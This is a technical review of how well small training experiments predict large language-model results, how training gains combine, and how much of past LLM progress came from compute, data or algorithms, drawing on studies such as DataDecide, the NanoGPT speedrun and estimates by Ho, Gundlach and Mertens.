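The figures in the right-hand column show only that bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a larger one, because Heineman and colleagues' definition of decision accuracy uses the same measure at both sizes. A developer also wants to know whether the larger model will solve more problems. In DataDecide, the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer predicted larger models' programming scores with about 80 per cent accuracy, but it did not predict their scores on two mathematics tests.

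Other remedies gave smaller improvements. When the small models had 60 million parameters, averaging the scores of several late checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-test average from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points over using all 57. Other researchers had found a lot of wrongly marked answers in many of the noisiest subjects.

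The learning rate also affects how well small tests predict which datasets will work best for larger models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) drew on more than 20,000 runs. At standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of datasets had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the larger models' ranking, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much lower learning rates improved the agreement on nearly every measure. A standard rate may suit some datasets better than others, so a small test would partly measure how well each dataset fits the rate.

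All these studies use targets that are small by frontier standards. The largest DataDecide models used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and Microsoft's main run used nearly 10,000 times as much. An accuracy of 80 per cent over a sevenfold increase in model size may not hold over a much larger increase.

### When the winner changes with size

Microsoft found one such failure while training an earlier generation of its model. It prepared two data mixtures, one with about 50 per cent code and one with much more science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mixture had the lower loss on held-out science text, as intended. After checks at intermediate sizes, Microsoft trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens. The two runs differed only in the proportions of their data sources.

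The science-heavy model had the lower loss on science at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through training and finished ahead. Discovering this took runs of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two science sources that contained good text but many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8 per cent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 per cent of the code-heavy one. A small model could still learn from them, but the larger one probably ran out of new things to learn. Microsoft AI did not test this explanation by removing the sources and training again.

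For its final model, Microsoft limited each dataset to eight repeats and trained several thousand small models on different mixtures. It then tested a few of the best mixtures with about 2.8 times the compute, and the same one came out best. This is some evidence that the ranking holds at larger scale, but the main run was far larger still.

OpenAI had similar experiences with architecture and training methods. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". He gave no figures, but his remark is consistent with Microsoft's experience and with the Tencent architecture tests, in which one design helped a 1.2-billion-parameter model but made training fail at 3 billion.

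Small tests can also reject changes that would have helped a larger model. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time because the model was too weak to benefit. Developers who test only on small models would miss such a gain. A ladder of test models of increasing size helps if the gain grows steadily with size, because developers may see the trend before the gain is large enough to be useful. But it can't reveal an ability that appears only in models larger than the largest one tested.

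### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A change can also fail at a larger size because settings such as the learning rate are wrong for that size. Tuning the learning rate on the largest model would mean training it several times, so developers find the best value on a small model and convert it for the large one.

The conversion depends on width, the length of each token's list of numbers. Every entry in a layer's output is a sum over the layer's whole input. If the input becomes eight times as long and each weight still changes by the same amount, the output can change eight times as much, and a learning rate that was safe in the small model becomes too high. Maximal update parameterisation, usually written μP, corrects for this. For most of the matrices, the rule is:

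learning rate at width n = η × n0 / n

Here n0 is the width of the small model and η is the best learning rate found for that model. The method also makes the random starting weights smaller in wider models.

In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with mixture-of-experts models at the Korean company Kakao. They tried nine learning rates at each of four widths. The narrowest model had 0.3 billion active parameters, and the widest, eight times as wide, had 3.6 billion. With μP, the same η was best at all four widths, while without it the best learning rate shifted.

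The best learning rate also depends on how long training lasts. Kim and colleagues trained small models at several learning rates and measured the loss every 10 billion tokens. They fitted a curve to find the best rate at each point, then extrapolated the trend to 10 trillion tokens. The small runs together used about 1 per cent of the compute of the main run, which trained a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Training was stable and the model did well on tests, so the predicted learning rate was workable, though only further runs at full size could show whether it was the best.

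Kim and colleagues left out two settings that developers often change between small and large models. They kept the number of layers fixed because earlier work found that learning rates carry over unreliably when depth changes. They also chose the batch size to make full use of the chips, because published studies disagree on how the best batch size grows with compute or data.

Depth needs its own correction because each layer adds its output to a running total. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for models that become both wider and deeper. An older rule divides each block's contribution by the square root of the number of layers, L. It suits blocks with a single matrix, but Transformer blocks have several, and training changes them all at once. Dividing by L instead keeps the combined effect of these changes about the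 same at any depth. In GPT-2-style models, dividing by L let the researchers reuse settings across sizes, which often failed with standard training and the older rule.

Even when the correct rule is known, copying settings doesn't always save compute. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when it does. Let a be the difference in loss between a well-tuned model of width n and an extremely wide one, and let b be the difference between their best learning rates. Near its lowest point, the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so using a learning rate that is wrong by b raises the loss by an amount proportional to b². Suppose that a shrinks in proportion to n^(−α) and b in proportion to n^(−β). Copying then beats tuning the large model directly, for the same total compute, if:

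β > α/2

The penalty for copying a slightly wrong setting to a wider model has to shrink faster than the benefit of the extra width. This condition can fail even with μP. In one artificial learning problem, the learning rate that looked best up to a width of 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks.

Ghosh and colleagues think that copying the best learning rate from a narrow language model to a wider one usually works because a few directions of change produce most of the fall in loss, and these directions behave almost identically at every width. They saw this pattern with Adam. With Muon, many more directions contributed to the fall in loss, so the best learning rate might carry over less reliably. The Kakao models were trained with Muon, and their best learning rate still carried over, at least across an eightfold range of widths.

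### Automated search

AI agents can now do much of this testing. In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had agents work on a small language-model training script. The agents edited the script, trained a model briefly after each edit, and kept the edits that improved validation loss. Agents are well suited to finding small gains because the work takes a lot of patience but little insight.

Automation also makes selection bias worse, because agents can try many more changes. The best of 100 useless changes will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If an agent keeps every edit that lowers the loss at all, it will accept about half of the useless ones. A developer can check the result by rerunning the original and final training scripts with new seeds, preferably at a larger model size, and comparing them on validation text that the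 agent never used.

Anthropic gives its models a different task, which is to make training code run faster. In June 2026, it reported that the speed-up they achieved had risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. The task doesn't test whether they can find better data or a training recipe that helps a model learn more from each token. Speed is also much easier to improve automatically, because an agent can measure it in a short test and the random seed makes little difference.

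Such large speed-ups are unlikely in code that engineers have already worked on heavily. When Microsoft moved the second generation of its model to new chips, four software improvements each made training 1.03 to 1.1 times as fast. Together they raised the share of the chips' peak speed that training used from 18 to 22 per cent, or by a factor of about 1.2.

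## Do small gains multiply when they are combined?

Small training gains build on one another, but the combined gain is usually less than the product of the individual gains. Ten fully independent changes, each equivalent to using 1.2 times the compute, would together be equivalent to using 6.2 times the compute. Experiments that measured changes both individually and together suggest a total closer to 3 or 4 times, and possibly much less.

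### The ideal case

Multipliers multiply when each change saves the same fraction of compute whatever else is in the recipe. If the old recipe needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss, the first change lowers that to 83 units, the second lowers it from 83 to 69, and the tenth leaves it at 16:

1.2^10 ≈ 6.2

The gains from some pairs of changes should nearly multiply. Suppose one change makes each parameter as useful as 1.2 old ones, and another does the same for each training token. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two changes together act roughly like 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the compute.

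A rough conversion shows what a gain of 6.2 times would do to a test score. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 published models and found that ten times the training compute raised a model's log-odds on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the score divided by the shortfall from a perfect score, so a score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0. (The scores allow for random guessing, which counts as zero.) If a better recipe acts like extra compute, a multiplier of M gives:

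new log-odds = old log-odds + 0.79 × log10(M)

For M = 6.2, the log-odds rise by 0.63, which takes a model from 50 per cent to about 65 per cent. A single change with M = 1.2 takes it from 50 per cent to only 51.6 per cent, a gain that ordinary variation between runs could hide.

The same multiplier moves a score most in the middle of its range. The 6.2-fold gain would lift a score of 10 per cent to 17 per cent, and a score of 90 per cent to 94 per cent. For small gains, the change in a score s is proportional to s × (1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 50 per cent but only 0.09 at 10 or 90 per cent. A model in the middle is close to getting many questions right, while for a model near either end, most questions are far too hard or already easy.

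### What happened when researchers combined changes

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains multiply. After ablating components one at a time, they trained a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but they measured only 1.33 times. For all the changes since the LSTM together, multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, while the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

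Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they are a simple way to express the shortfall. The logarithm of the actual gain, 7.9, is about two-thirds of the logarithm of the predicted gain, 21.7. If the same ratio held for the ten changes worth 1.2 each, together they would be worth 3.4 times the compute instead of 6.2 times, and the score would rise from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent.

That share may be too high for small changes. Most of the 7.9 comes from the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, which is a factor of about 6 in both the prediction and the measurement. Nearly all the shortfall comes from the four later changes, where less than a quarter of the predicted log gain appeared in the measurement.

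However, the figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to runs of at least 10^16 FLOP, while the comparison is at a loss that Transformers reach with about 10^15 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training curves instead, the four changes together gave a gain of 2.7. That figure is arguably fairer to compare with 3.55, because the single-change figures also come from individual training runs. The same method lowers the gain for the whole package from 7.9 to 5.9.

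Patel and Han's experiment with corpora and model recipes gives a similar answer. Upgrading both the corpus and the recipe had the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over the six years from 2019 to 2025. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for the model recipe, gives about 44. (The 15 and the 44 are calculated from Patel and Han's figures; they do not report either number.) Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Their error bars, one standard deviation either way, put the joint gain between about 11 and 20, and even the low ends of the two separate gains multiply to 26.

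The table applies each surviving share to the ten changes worth 1.2. All of its figures are arithmetic on the published results.

| Basis for the estimate | Share of log gain that survives | Ten changes together | Score, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full independence | 100% | 6.2 | 65% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, four later changes, individual curves | 78% | 4.2 | 62% |
| Patel and Han, data and model recipe | 71% | 3.7 | 61% |
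| Gundlach and colleagues, whole package, fitted curves | 67% | 3.4 | 60% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, four later changes, fitted curves | 23% | 1.5 | 54% |

These experiments used tiny models and particular sets of changes, so none of the shares is a general constant.

### Why Patel and Han call the gains independent

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains from data and model recipes as mostly independent. They fitted the scores of their 49 pairs with a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus:

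score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect

This explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores, leaving 12 per cent for interactions and noise. The result is compatible with a joint gain of 15 instead of 44.

An additive formula can fit a whole grid of scores well and still be wrong about the combination of two new parts. Suppose a model trained with the old corpus and the old recipe scores 40. Changing only the corpus raises the score to 50, and changing only the recipe raises it to 45. If changing both gives 51 instead of 55, the new recipe adds only 1 point on the new corpus instead of 5. An additive formula fitted to those four scores still explains 95 per cent of their variance.

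Even if the score gains add exactly, the compute multipliers may not multiply. Suppose the baseline's score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A corpus that adds 10.8 points is then worth 12 times the compute, and a recipe that adds 5.7 points is worth 3.7 times. Together they add 16.5 points, which would be worth about 44 times the compute. But if the score with both improvements rises by 14 points per tenfold increase, it also falls faster as compute is reduced. Cutting compute about 15-fold then erases the 16.5-point lead, so the combined multiplier is only about 15. Patel and Han measured the additive pattern at a single budget of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, whereas a multiplier compares runs at different budgets.

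It isn't clear how much each of these explanations contributes. Either way, a corpus that does well with one recipe will probably do well with another, but multiplying the two savings isn't a reliable way to forecast the result of adopting both.

### Why gains fall short

Two changes may fix the same fault. For example, the Muon variant that Xin re-tested lost nearly all of its apparent saving over ordinary Muon once ordinary Muon had a suitable weight decay. Data changes can overlap too. In DataComp-LM, adding books and Wikipedia helped only when the web text was loosely filtered.

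A new component can also change the best settings for the rest of the recipe. Mixture-of-experts models, for instance, need larger batches than dense ones. A developer who tests two changes separately and then combines them without retuning may lose some of both gains. Uneven tuning can make the separate gains look too large. Gundlach and colleagues usually tried three learning rates for each single ablation, but tested eight at each of eleven model sizes for their scaling curves. If some ablated models were poorly tuned, the older components would look worse than they were, and the product of the separate gains would be too high.

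Some components work best with others of the same generation. For example, the optimiser Adam helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used plain gradient descent or RMSProp. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

Software speed-ups, by contrast, can combine to give more than the product of their separate gains. Suppose a training step spends 60 milliseconds on attention and 40 on everything else. Doubling the speed of attention alone makes the step 1.43 times as fast, and doubling the speed of the rest alone makes it 1.25 times as fast. The product of these gains is 1.79, but making both changes cuts the step to 50 milliseconds, which is twice as fast. Each speed-up leaves the other part taking a larger share of the time, so speeding up that part then gives a larger gain.

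### Credit depends on the order

When changes interact, a developer can measure their combined gain, but there is no single correct figure for each change's contribution. The table gives the compute that a made-up recipe needs to reach a fixed loss, with and without changes A and B.

| | A and B fix the same fault | A works only with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old recipe | 120 | 120 |
| A only | 80 | 120 |
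| B only | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 75 | 75 |
| Actual combined gain | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Product of gains when added singly to the old recipe | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Product of gains when removed singly from the new recipe | 1.4 | 2.1 |

If A and B fix the same fault, the order in which the developer adds them changes the gain measured for each, but not the final model. If A is added first, its gain is 1.5 and B's is only 1.07. If B is added first, its gain is 1.2 and A's is 1.33.

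An ablation measures how much a change contributes when it is added last. This understates the value of changes that overlap, because when one is removed, the other still provides some of the same benefit. It also overstates the value of changes that need each other, because removing one makes the other less effective. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations, and their predicted total was too high. Setting aside any tuning problems, this points more to components that work better together, as in the car analogy, than to components that fix the same fault.

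One remedy is to average over every possible order. In the first column, this gives A a gain of 1.41 and B a gain of 1.13, which multiply to exactly 1.6 before rounding. But for a full average over ten changes, a developer would have to train all 1,024 possible recipes. Testing each candidate on top of all the changes accepted so far, as Microsoft AI does, takes much less compute. Gains measured this way, at the same loss, multiply to the true total, but the gain credited to each change still depends on when it was added.

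### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which each entry builds on the last. The task in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is to train a language model on eight H100 graphics processors, as fast as possible, to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a filtered web dataset. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

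Contestants can change the architecture, optimiser, batch size and almost anything else, but not the stream of training or validation tokens. They can't use certain compiler options that save a few seconds but take a long time to prepare. Because results vary between runs, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target at the 1 per cent significance level.

The times below are from Jordan's list up to January 2025. The last column is each record's previous time divided by its new one.

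| Record | Main changes | Time (minutes) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Karpathy's baseline | 45 | – |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | Muon | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 |
| 5 | New activation function, normalised queries and keys, new starting weights | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 6 | Muon's work divided among the chips | 13.1 | 1.16 |
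| 7 | Newer version of the training software | 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 8 | Separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens | 10.8 | 1.11 |
| 9 | Connections that skip layers, momentum warm-up, a cap on output scores | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 10 | Less precise numbers for intermediate results | 7.8 | 1.05 |
| 11 | More skip connections, doubled learning rate | 7.2 | 1.08 |
| 12 | Faster attention software, much longer sequences | 5.03 | 1.43 |
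| 13 | Attention range that grows during training | 4.66 | 1.08 |
| 14–21 | Eight further records | 2.93 | 1.02 to 1.12 each |

The total speed-up by then was about 15-fold. The five largest steps account for a factor of 5, and the other fifteen for a factor of about 3. Later steps were mostly much smaller. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up over the baseline. The 56 records after number 21 improved the time by an average of about 1.3 per cent each. By July 2026, there were 82 steps and a 33-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's news report *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

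The gains in the table multiply by construction, because each is a record's improvement over the previous one. The contest therefore can't show how much each change would have improved the original baseline. It does show that many mostly small gains can produce a large total if contestants test each change on top of the earlier ones.

The list also contains clear interactions. Dividing Muon's work among the chips gave a gain of 1.16 in record 6, but would have gained nothing without Muon. Record 9 introduced a cap on the model's output scores, and record 18 gained another 5 per cent by halving it. Some later changes removed parts of the model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of progress in 2025, describes dropping one layer's feed-forward block after an ablation found that it mattered least. Slightly more training steps partly made up for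 its removal, and the run still finished about 1.5 seconds sooner.

The same account roughly estimates that 16 changes each saved between half a second and 4 seconds. These estimates add up to 28 seconds, somewhat less than the total improvement of 35 to 40 seconds. A stack of changes can also contain parts that have no effect. METR reports that an AI system working on the contest found a setting for the attention range that the compiled code had not used for months.

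Most of the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay from the project behind Gundlach and colleagues' study, used AI tools to estimate each record's FLOP, and from these estimates it attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to anything other than fewer FLOP. Yet records 6, 7 and 10, which mainly changed how the software ran, gave a combined gain of 1.33. Both figures could be right if other changes used the chips less efficiently, as Muon did until record 6 divided up its work.

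### Limits of the speedrun

The 31-fold speed-up is a poor guide to how much a modern developer could still gain, because the baseline was a 2019 design. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from existing papers or software, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work and only 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest.

The record also leaves out failed attempts. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Using these interviews and an AI model's estimates, METR calculated that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, although it considers the figure very uncertain. Automated search has found further small gains. In a version of the contest limited mainly to the optimiser and its settings, AI agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks and used 14,000 hours of graphics-processor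 time, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). They cut the human record of 2,990 training steps by 2 per cent, to 2,930.

Because the data is fixed, contestants can't filter it or add new sources, the changes that produced the larger of the two gains in Patel and Han's experiment. They can't change the tokeniser either. In January 2025, one contestant used a better tokeniser to finish in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, but the run didn't count.

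The main doubt is whether the gains carry over to larger models. Some, such as those from settings finely tuned for a run of less than two minutes, may be specific to this size. Jordan agrees that some of the methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores. To show that others do, he scaled up the version from October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the records from the same day as that version were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. The first ratio measures the cost of reaching a test score and the second measures training time, but the comparison suggests that much of the combined gain remained when the model was twelve times as large. The larger model is still small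 by current standards, with less than a twentieth of the active parameters of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1.

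## Did many small gains drive past progress, or a few large changes and more compute?

More compute is the largest measured cause of progress in language models. The most detailed reconstruction of the remaining progress covers 2012 to 2023 and attributes most of it to two large changes, both of which became more valuable as training runs grew. Smaller changes contributed about an eighth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But the reconstruction includes no experiments on data, and some researchers think data mattered more than algorithms in recent years. It also ends before reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

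### The estimate of 22,000

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to published results from more than 200 models. The formula uses a model's number of parameters, number of training tokens and publication date to estimate how well the model predicts text. If later models did better than earlier ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text, Ho and colleagues counted the difference as algorithmic progress.

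By this measure, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023, a little over four orders of magnitude. Training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude in roughly the same period. So even with this high estimate of software progress, more compute accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

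The estimate is very uncertain because the models differ in many ways at once. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls clearly false in his essay for Epoch AI. If the developers with the best recipes also tend to have the most compute, researchers can't use the data to cleanly separate the effects of software and compute. Ho cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the central estimate is still about 3 times a year, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

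The formula also does not identify which changes were responsible. Ho and his co-authors tried to separate recipes that need fewer training tokens from recipes that need fewer parameters. Most of the gain seemed to come from needing fewer tokens, but small adjustments to the fitting method sometimes reversed the result.

### Two changes that gained value with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain change by change. The innovations they tested on small models together gave less than a factor of 10. Published estimates for others contributed less than another factor of 10, so the total was under 100. They also found that papers introducing a new method report much larger gains from it than later papers that include it in a broader comparison.

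The largest change of the period was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Ho and colleagues estimated that it was worth 60 times the compute, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of only about 6 in small runs. The Transformer's advantage should be much larger in a large run, however, because its scaling curve is steeper. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 value on a trend line through notable models, and split the total gain over an LSTM into three parts. The last column is calculated from their figures.

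| Change | Compute multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of log gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing to Chinchilla's split of parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88 per cent of the log gain. The total gain is still about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisers and many small untested changes might account for the difference.

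These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version, from 2025, gave a total of 6,930 for 2023 and over 20,000 for the 2025 compute level. Ho's essay discusses the larger figure.

### The gain from rebalancing

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models and little into more text. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of their models, a parameter count that left out the table for converting tokens into numbers, and a learning-rate warm-up of fixed length. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of following this advice with a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

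loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.22. A model with 3.2 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens has the same predicted loss and needs only 1/3.7 of the compute. (This version of the formula favours more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.)

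The saving from rebalancing grows with scale. The two rules are equally good at about 10^19 FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. By the same formula, the saving is a factor of 1.8 at 10^21 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23.

The calculated reconstruction may give rebalancing too much credit, because real developers did not fully follow the old rule. At Gopher's compute, the rule would have given a model with about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, and the formula gives a factor of about 13 for rebalancing that model. Gopher actually had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the factor is about 4. Correcting for this would shift credit from rebalancing to the Transformer without changing the total.

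### Progress without new inventions

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older recipe researchers compare against. Suppose a developer uses the same recipe every year, a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, and only increases the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the recipe's compute multiplier relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. They assume a constant multiplier of 2 relative to a dense Transformer, so the measured rate of progress in that comparison is zero.

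Both rates describe the same models, so a historical estimate like Ho and colleagues' can show steady algorithmic progress for years after a single invention, as long as developers keep increasing compute. The zero is a simplification, since the tests at Ant Group showed that the gain from a mixture of experts also grows with compute.

This kind of progress helps the developers with the largest budgets most. Someone who trains only small models gets a factor of about 6 from the switch to Transformers, rather than hundreds. This progress would also slow if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding new ideas at the same pace.

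### How far the curves can be extended

The largest Transformer runs behind these figures used about 10^18 FLOP, so the Transformer curve extends about four orders of magnitude beyond the data. The LSTM curve extends more than eight orders of magnitude beyond its data. The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, and an LSTM would need 3,360 times 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^25, to match the 2023 recipe.

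Over such distances, a small error in the slope has a huge effect. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they let that loss change too. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

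The comparison is also uncertain because researchers have published little about how to scale up LSTMs, and better tuning might have made the LSTM curve steeper. Droppo and Elibol provided some independent evidence for a real difference in 2021, when they found that Transformers for speech also had a steeper curve than LSTMs. However, Bansal and colleagues found little difference in 2022 between several Transformer designs and a hybrid of an LSTM and a Transformer, although they measured how loss falls with more data rather than more compute. The Transformer's advantage quite likely grows with scale, but the figure of 3,360 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

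### The case for data

Neither study was designed to measure the value of better data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict standard texts, a measure that can miss much of the benefit of filtering training data.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever remains after forecasters subtract the effect of compute. From his experience in the field, he thinks few algorithmic changes of the past three years had a massive impact. The main ones he names are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully chosen data. Both depend on the right datasets. He regards query and key normalisation, smaller experts, better balancing between experts and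 perhaps Muon as minor by comparison.

Millidge also points to a shift from barely filtered web text to processed and synthetic text aimed at particular tasks, according to the essay for Epoch AI. Developers spend heavily on this work, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. The spending shows that developers consider the data valuable, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

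The best measurement supporting his view comes from Patel and Han's experiment, in which better data helped as much as 12.0 times the compute, and better model recipes as much as 3.7 times. But their models were small, and their tests suited filtered web text. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the best dataset in the DataComp-LM results was about 10 times as efficient but most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other.

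Distillation can reduce training compute even further. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation helps explain why small models improved so quickly, because matching a level that another model has already reached takes much less compute. It explains less about the largest models, because someone has to train the stronger model first.

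Ho thinks that both data and scale-dependent changes matter, though he isn't sure they add up to the rates of progress he and others have estimated. He notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more naturally than an old invention whose value grows only with larger runs.

### Can the gains compound for years?

Amodei estimates that the cost of a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of about 4 a year. He uses this estimate to argue that DeepSeek's cheap 2024 model was roughly on trend. He says the model came close to the performance of US models 7 to 10 months older. At that rate, costs should fall by a factor of about 2.2 to 3.2 over 7 to 10 months.

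The exact rate makes a large difference over long periods. A commentary on his essay, *Anthropic CEO*, contrasts the rate of 4 times a year with a 2020 estimate of 1.68. Over seven years, the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 38 and the higher rate to about 16,000.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, finds the figure of 16,000 implausible for improvements to Transformers alone. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 are worth perhaps 10 times the compute, on top of the gain from the Transformer itself. He first guessed 3 to 5 times but raised the figure after readers objected.

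Byrnes considers several other kinds of progress separately. The original Transformer needed so much memory for long texts that chips would have been idle most of the time, and methods such as sharing keys and values between heads removed this obstacle. He thinks these methods were very important but found no figure for their value. Software speedups have a limit, because chips can't exceed their peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. As chips get faster and clusters grow, engineers also have to work hard just to keep them running at the same share of peak speed.

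As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's CORE score. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. That is a factor of about 600, or a halving every nine months. Part of the drop comes from newer chips rather than better algorithms. Nanochat also trains on selected educational web pages, while GPT-2 used pages linked from Reddit. CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, so better text probably explains a good part of the saving.

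The disagreement with Amodei is smaller than the factor of 16,000 suggests. Amodei counts cost, which can fall because of better hardware, and his figure may describe recent years better than the whole period since 2018. Byrnes's guess of a 10-fold gain may be too low for small models. The 31-fold speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun came mostly from doing less arithmetic, with the training text fixed, so many changes made after 2018 can together give more than a 10-fold gain in at least one setting.

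### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens and colleagues approached the question from the opposite direction in February 2026. They did not run experiments, but compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures improvements shared by all developers. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage, which could come from better data, engineering or a stronger model to learn from. The remainder is specific to each model. An effect of size E is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(E/0.79). For example, the period effect was 0.69 higher for the last nine months than for the first year, so shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times the compute.

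They then broke down the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fall in the compute needed to score about 15 per cent, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
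| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would predict a larger rise in the best score than the one observed. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance. If so, small training improvements did little to raise the best score, however much they helped elsewhere.

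### How firm is the 80 to 90 per cent?

The figure depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, which is eight times the value Mohri and colleagues cite for frontier pretraining. With the lower value, compute would contribute about 2.2 to the rise of 2.5, instead of 2.9. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 appears so inefficient for an OpenAI model.

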